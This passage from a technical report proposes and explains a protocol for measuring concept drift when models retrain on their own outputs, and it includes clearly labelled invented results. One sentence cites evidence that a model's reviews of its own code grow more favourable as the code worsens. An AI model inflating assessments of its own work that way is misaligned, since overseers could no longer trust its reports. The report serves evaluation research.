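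The rest of the ranking depends on the measure. LLaVA paired with the image generator SDXL did comparatively well on MGG but poorly on MCD, because it kept drawing the main objects while the rest of the scene changed. An earlier version of the paper also estimated how fast similarity to the original caption declined. It declined most slowly for BAGEL, followed by BLIP3-o, Show-o, Janus Pro, Janus 1.3B, VILA-U and LLaVA with SDXL. By those estimates, each time the number of generations doubles, similarity falls by about 4 percent for BAGEL and about 9 percent for LLaVA with SDXL.

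MGG also shows which features disappear. Accuracy fell fastest for positions and for matching colors to objects. Counts were fragile too, since "three dogs" could become "some dogs", which leaves the number unspecified. A similarity score would combine all these changes into a single decline, and it could not distinguish a concept that lost jeweller's screwdrivers from one that gained chisels.

Specific questions can make that distinction. *UniCorn* (2026) introduces a test in which a model draws a picture from an instruction and then answers questions about the picture, and a separate model judges the answers. The procedure in *A Model-Internal Protocol for Assessing Multimodal Models as Integrated Systems* (2026) starts with a picture and a question about it. The model describes the picture, draws a new one from the description and uses the new picture to answer the original question. None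 of these loops retrains a model, so they measure what a system loses when it converts between pictures and words.

### A protocol for one concept

The following protocol is new to this report and untested. It applies the same idea to a concept that a model relearns in every generation, using the screwdriver as an example.

**The run needs a fixed reference set.** People label 200 typical screwdrivers, 200 rare valid ones and 200 edge cases, such as sharpened screwdrivers that now serve as chisels. No model trains on these items, and their labels don't change during the run. Generated examples cannot replace them, because a diagnosis based on generated data can miss failures that involve rare patterns (*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, 2026). The same survey cites evidence that a model's reviews of its own code can become more favorable while the code gets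 worse, which is a reason to have people do the labelling.

A self-retraining test should run four loops, one with selection, one with real data, one with both, and one with neither. All other settings should stay the same, since the loop's design can determine the result. In the loops without real data, each generation's outputs replace the earlier training data.

**A run should use several starting points.** Three of the five starting models learn from different samples of real screwdrivers. The other two start with a concept that is deliberately too wide or too narrow, which helps to expose false priors. *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) similarly used varied starting points to study BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. It ran ten chains from each of 20 sentences, half with high probability under BERT and half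 with low. Retraining takes much more compute than rewriting a sentence, so two chains per starting model may have to be enough.

**Each generation should use new random draws.** *Break Step* (2026) shows that repeating the same draws in each generation can make a model lose diversity quickly. Seven checkpoints lost diversity this way but kept it when the draws were independent. A researcher who repeats the draws could therefore mistake a software flaw for a property of the concept.

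**Each chain should run for at least ten generations.** In *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026), the average drift of eight models rose steadily until about the seventh generation and then nearly levelled off. That result comes from one system, and drift may rise again after levelling off. Some of the BERT chains repeated the same sentence for thousands of steps until Yamakoshi and colleagues added occasional restarts. A few of the screwdriver chains should therefore continue well past ten generations.

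At each generation, the researcher records three things:

- the share of rare valid cases that the model accepts
- the share of edge cases that it accepts
- the position of its boundary, measured with a series of screwdrivers that differ only in length, from 2 millimetres to a metre

For a generator, someone also has to choose a probability above which an item counts as accepted, and keep it fixed.

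The reference set contains only edge cases that someone thought of, so in each generation people should also label a sample of items that the current model accepts but the starting model rejected. This sample might include a kind of edge case that nobody had foreseen.

### Reading four patterns

The results below are invented. They show four models after ten generations of retraining on their own outputs, without selection or real data. Each result is an average over ten chains, and all four models started from the same values.

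| Invented result | Rare valid cases accepted | Edge cases accepted | Lengths accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 80% | 10% | 8–40 cm |
| Shrinking | 45% | 4% | 13–30 cm |
| Widening | 88% | 31% | 3–55 cm |
| Moving | 52% | 27% | 4–24 cm |
| Unchanged | 79% | 10% | 8–40 cm |

With 200 cases in each group, a share near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Comparisons between generations are more precise because the cases stay the same.

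If the model's range shrinks, the loop is losing valid screwdrivers, so training on the model's own outputs would make it less useful. Here the model rejects 12 more edge cases than before, but also 70 more rare valid screwdrivers. Shrinkage does not show that the original concept was loose, since even the closure algorithm's range shrinks under replacement. Small samples and a sampler that favours typical outputs can both cause it. If doubling the number of examples per generation roughly halves the number of valid screwdrivers lost in each generation, small samples are probably responsible. If that number hardly changes, the sampler is a likelier cause.

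When retraining widens the concept, the new members come from the learner's own bias, and the 42 newly accepted edge cases show where the boundary needs negative examples. But the model also accepts 16 more rare valid cases, so part of the widening corrects a concept that was too narrow. The original boundary may also have depended on labelled negatives that the retraining loop left out. Putting them back would test this. If the concept then no longer widens, its own members were not enough to define it.

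**Moving.** This model lost large screwdrivers and gained tiny ones. Chance would be the obvious explanation if the ten chains had moved in different directions, but if they all moved toward small sizes, the learner probably has a bias in that direction. A concept that moves only in the loops with selection is probably shifting toward whatever the selection rewards, such as low cost. A concept that moves only when the loop includes real data may point to a problem with that data. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a loop that keeps receiving real data from the same biased source converges to the biased distribution.

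An **unchanged** result means that retraining under these settings produced no overall change large enough to measure. For example, the model still accepts 20 of the 200 edge cases. Changes in individual cases can cancel out in the averages. A fall from 160 to 158 accepted rare cases could mean that the model stopped accepting 22 and started accepting 20 others, so the researcher should compare the cases one by one.

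Memorization is another possible explanation. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) uses repeated self-generation to look for examples from a model's training data, on the reasoning that memorized material may persist while other outputs drift.

A researcher could test whether the run detects faults by planting one. For example, they could teach a copy of the model to accept screwdrivers 2 millimetres long, then put it through the same retraining loops. If the copy's results also stay unchanged, the run cannot detect that kind of fault, so the original model's stability is no evidence that the fault is absent.

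### Direct checks

People can find a model's common mistakes by labelling a sample of the things it accepts, but finding rare ones takes many more labels. If 1 percent of the accepted things are edge cases, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one. If the share is one in a million, the same chance requires about three million labels.

A self-retraining run can also reveal faults that nobody would have put in a benchmark. When Yamakoshi and colleagues asked people to rate how natural BERT's sentences sounded, the low-rated ones included one about a woman who grew up with "three sisters and ten sisters". Mollah and colleagues had people rate and rank single descriptions and pictures without knowing which model had made them. The loop shows how errors build on one another, which such ratings of current outputs do not.

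Searching directly for unusual objects that score highly is a better way than retraining to find the cases an optimizer would exploit. The researcher keeps the model fixed, looks for objects that it accepts with high confidence or that are unusually easy to make, and shows the top results to people. A retraining loop with selection performs a similar search much more slowly, and a loop without selection may never get near these objects. A direct search can still miss cases that its score doesn't favor or that its method of generating candidates doesn't reach.

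Anomaly detection is usually the check that takes the least work. A program measures how far each accepted item lies from the training examples and flags the most distant ones. It needs no retraining and no labels for edge cases. However, it would flag a jeweller's screwdriver along with a useless tiny one, so a person still has to judge the flagged items. It would also miss a poisoned burrito that looks and weighs the same as a good one.

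The loop takes much more computation. Four loops, each with ten chains of ten generations, require 400 rounds of training. In Neon's experiments, brief fine-tuning usually took about 0.4 to 3 percent of the computation used to train the original model. At 1 percent per round, the full protocol would take four times as much computation as training the original model, and labels would be an additional expense. Fine-tuning each generation from its predecessor's weights would also test something different from training each one from scratch.

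Looped prompting takes less compute than retraining, so it can be used first to suggest which concepts might justify a retraining run. Zhu and Griffiths needed about 1,200 prompts for a set of 100 chains. They used a statistical test to find when the answers had settled, which took seven or eight rounds in their experiments on causes. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) used 1,800 chains of 50 steps across six models.

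The loop's main advantage is that it shows how a learner generalizes from its own outputs, which none of the direct checks can do. A developer who plans to train on generated data needs to know this, and running a small version of the planned loop is the most direct way to find out. If a model will never train on its own outputs, the developer would probably find more edge cases by spending the same money on search and human labelling.
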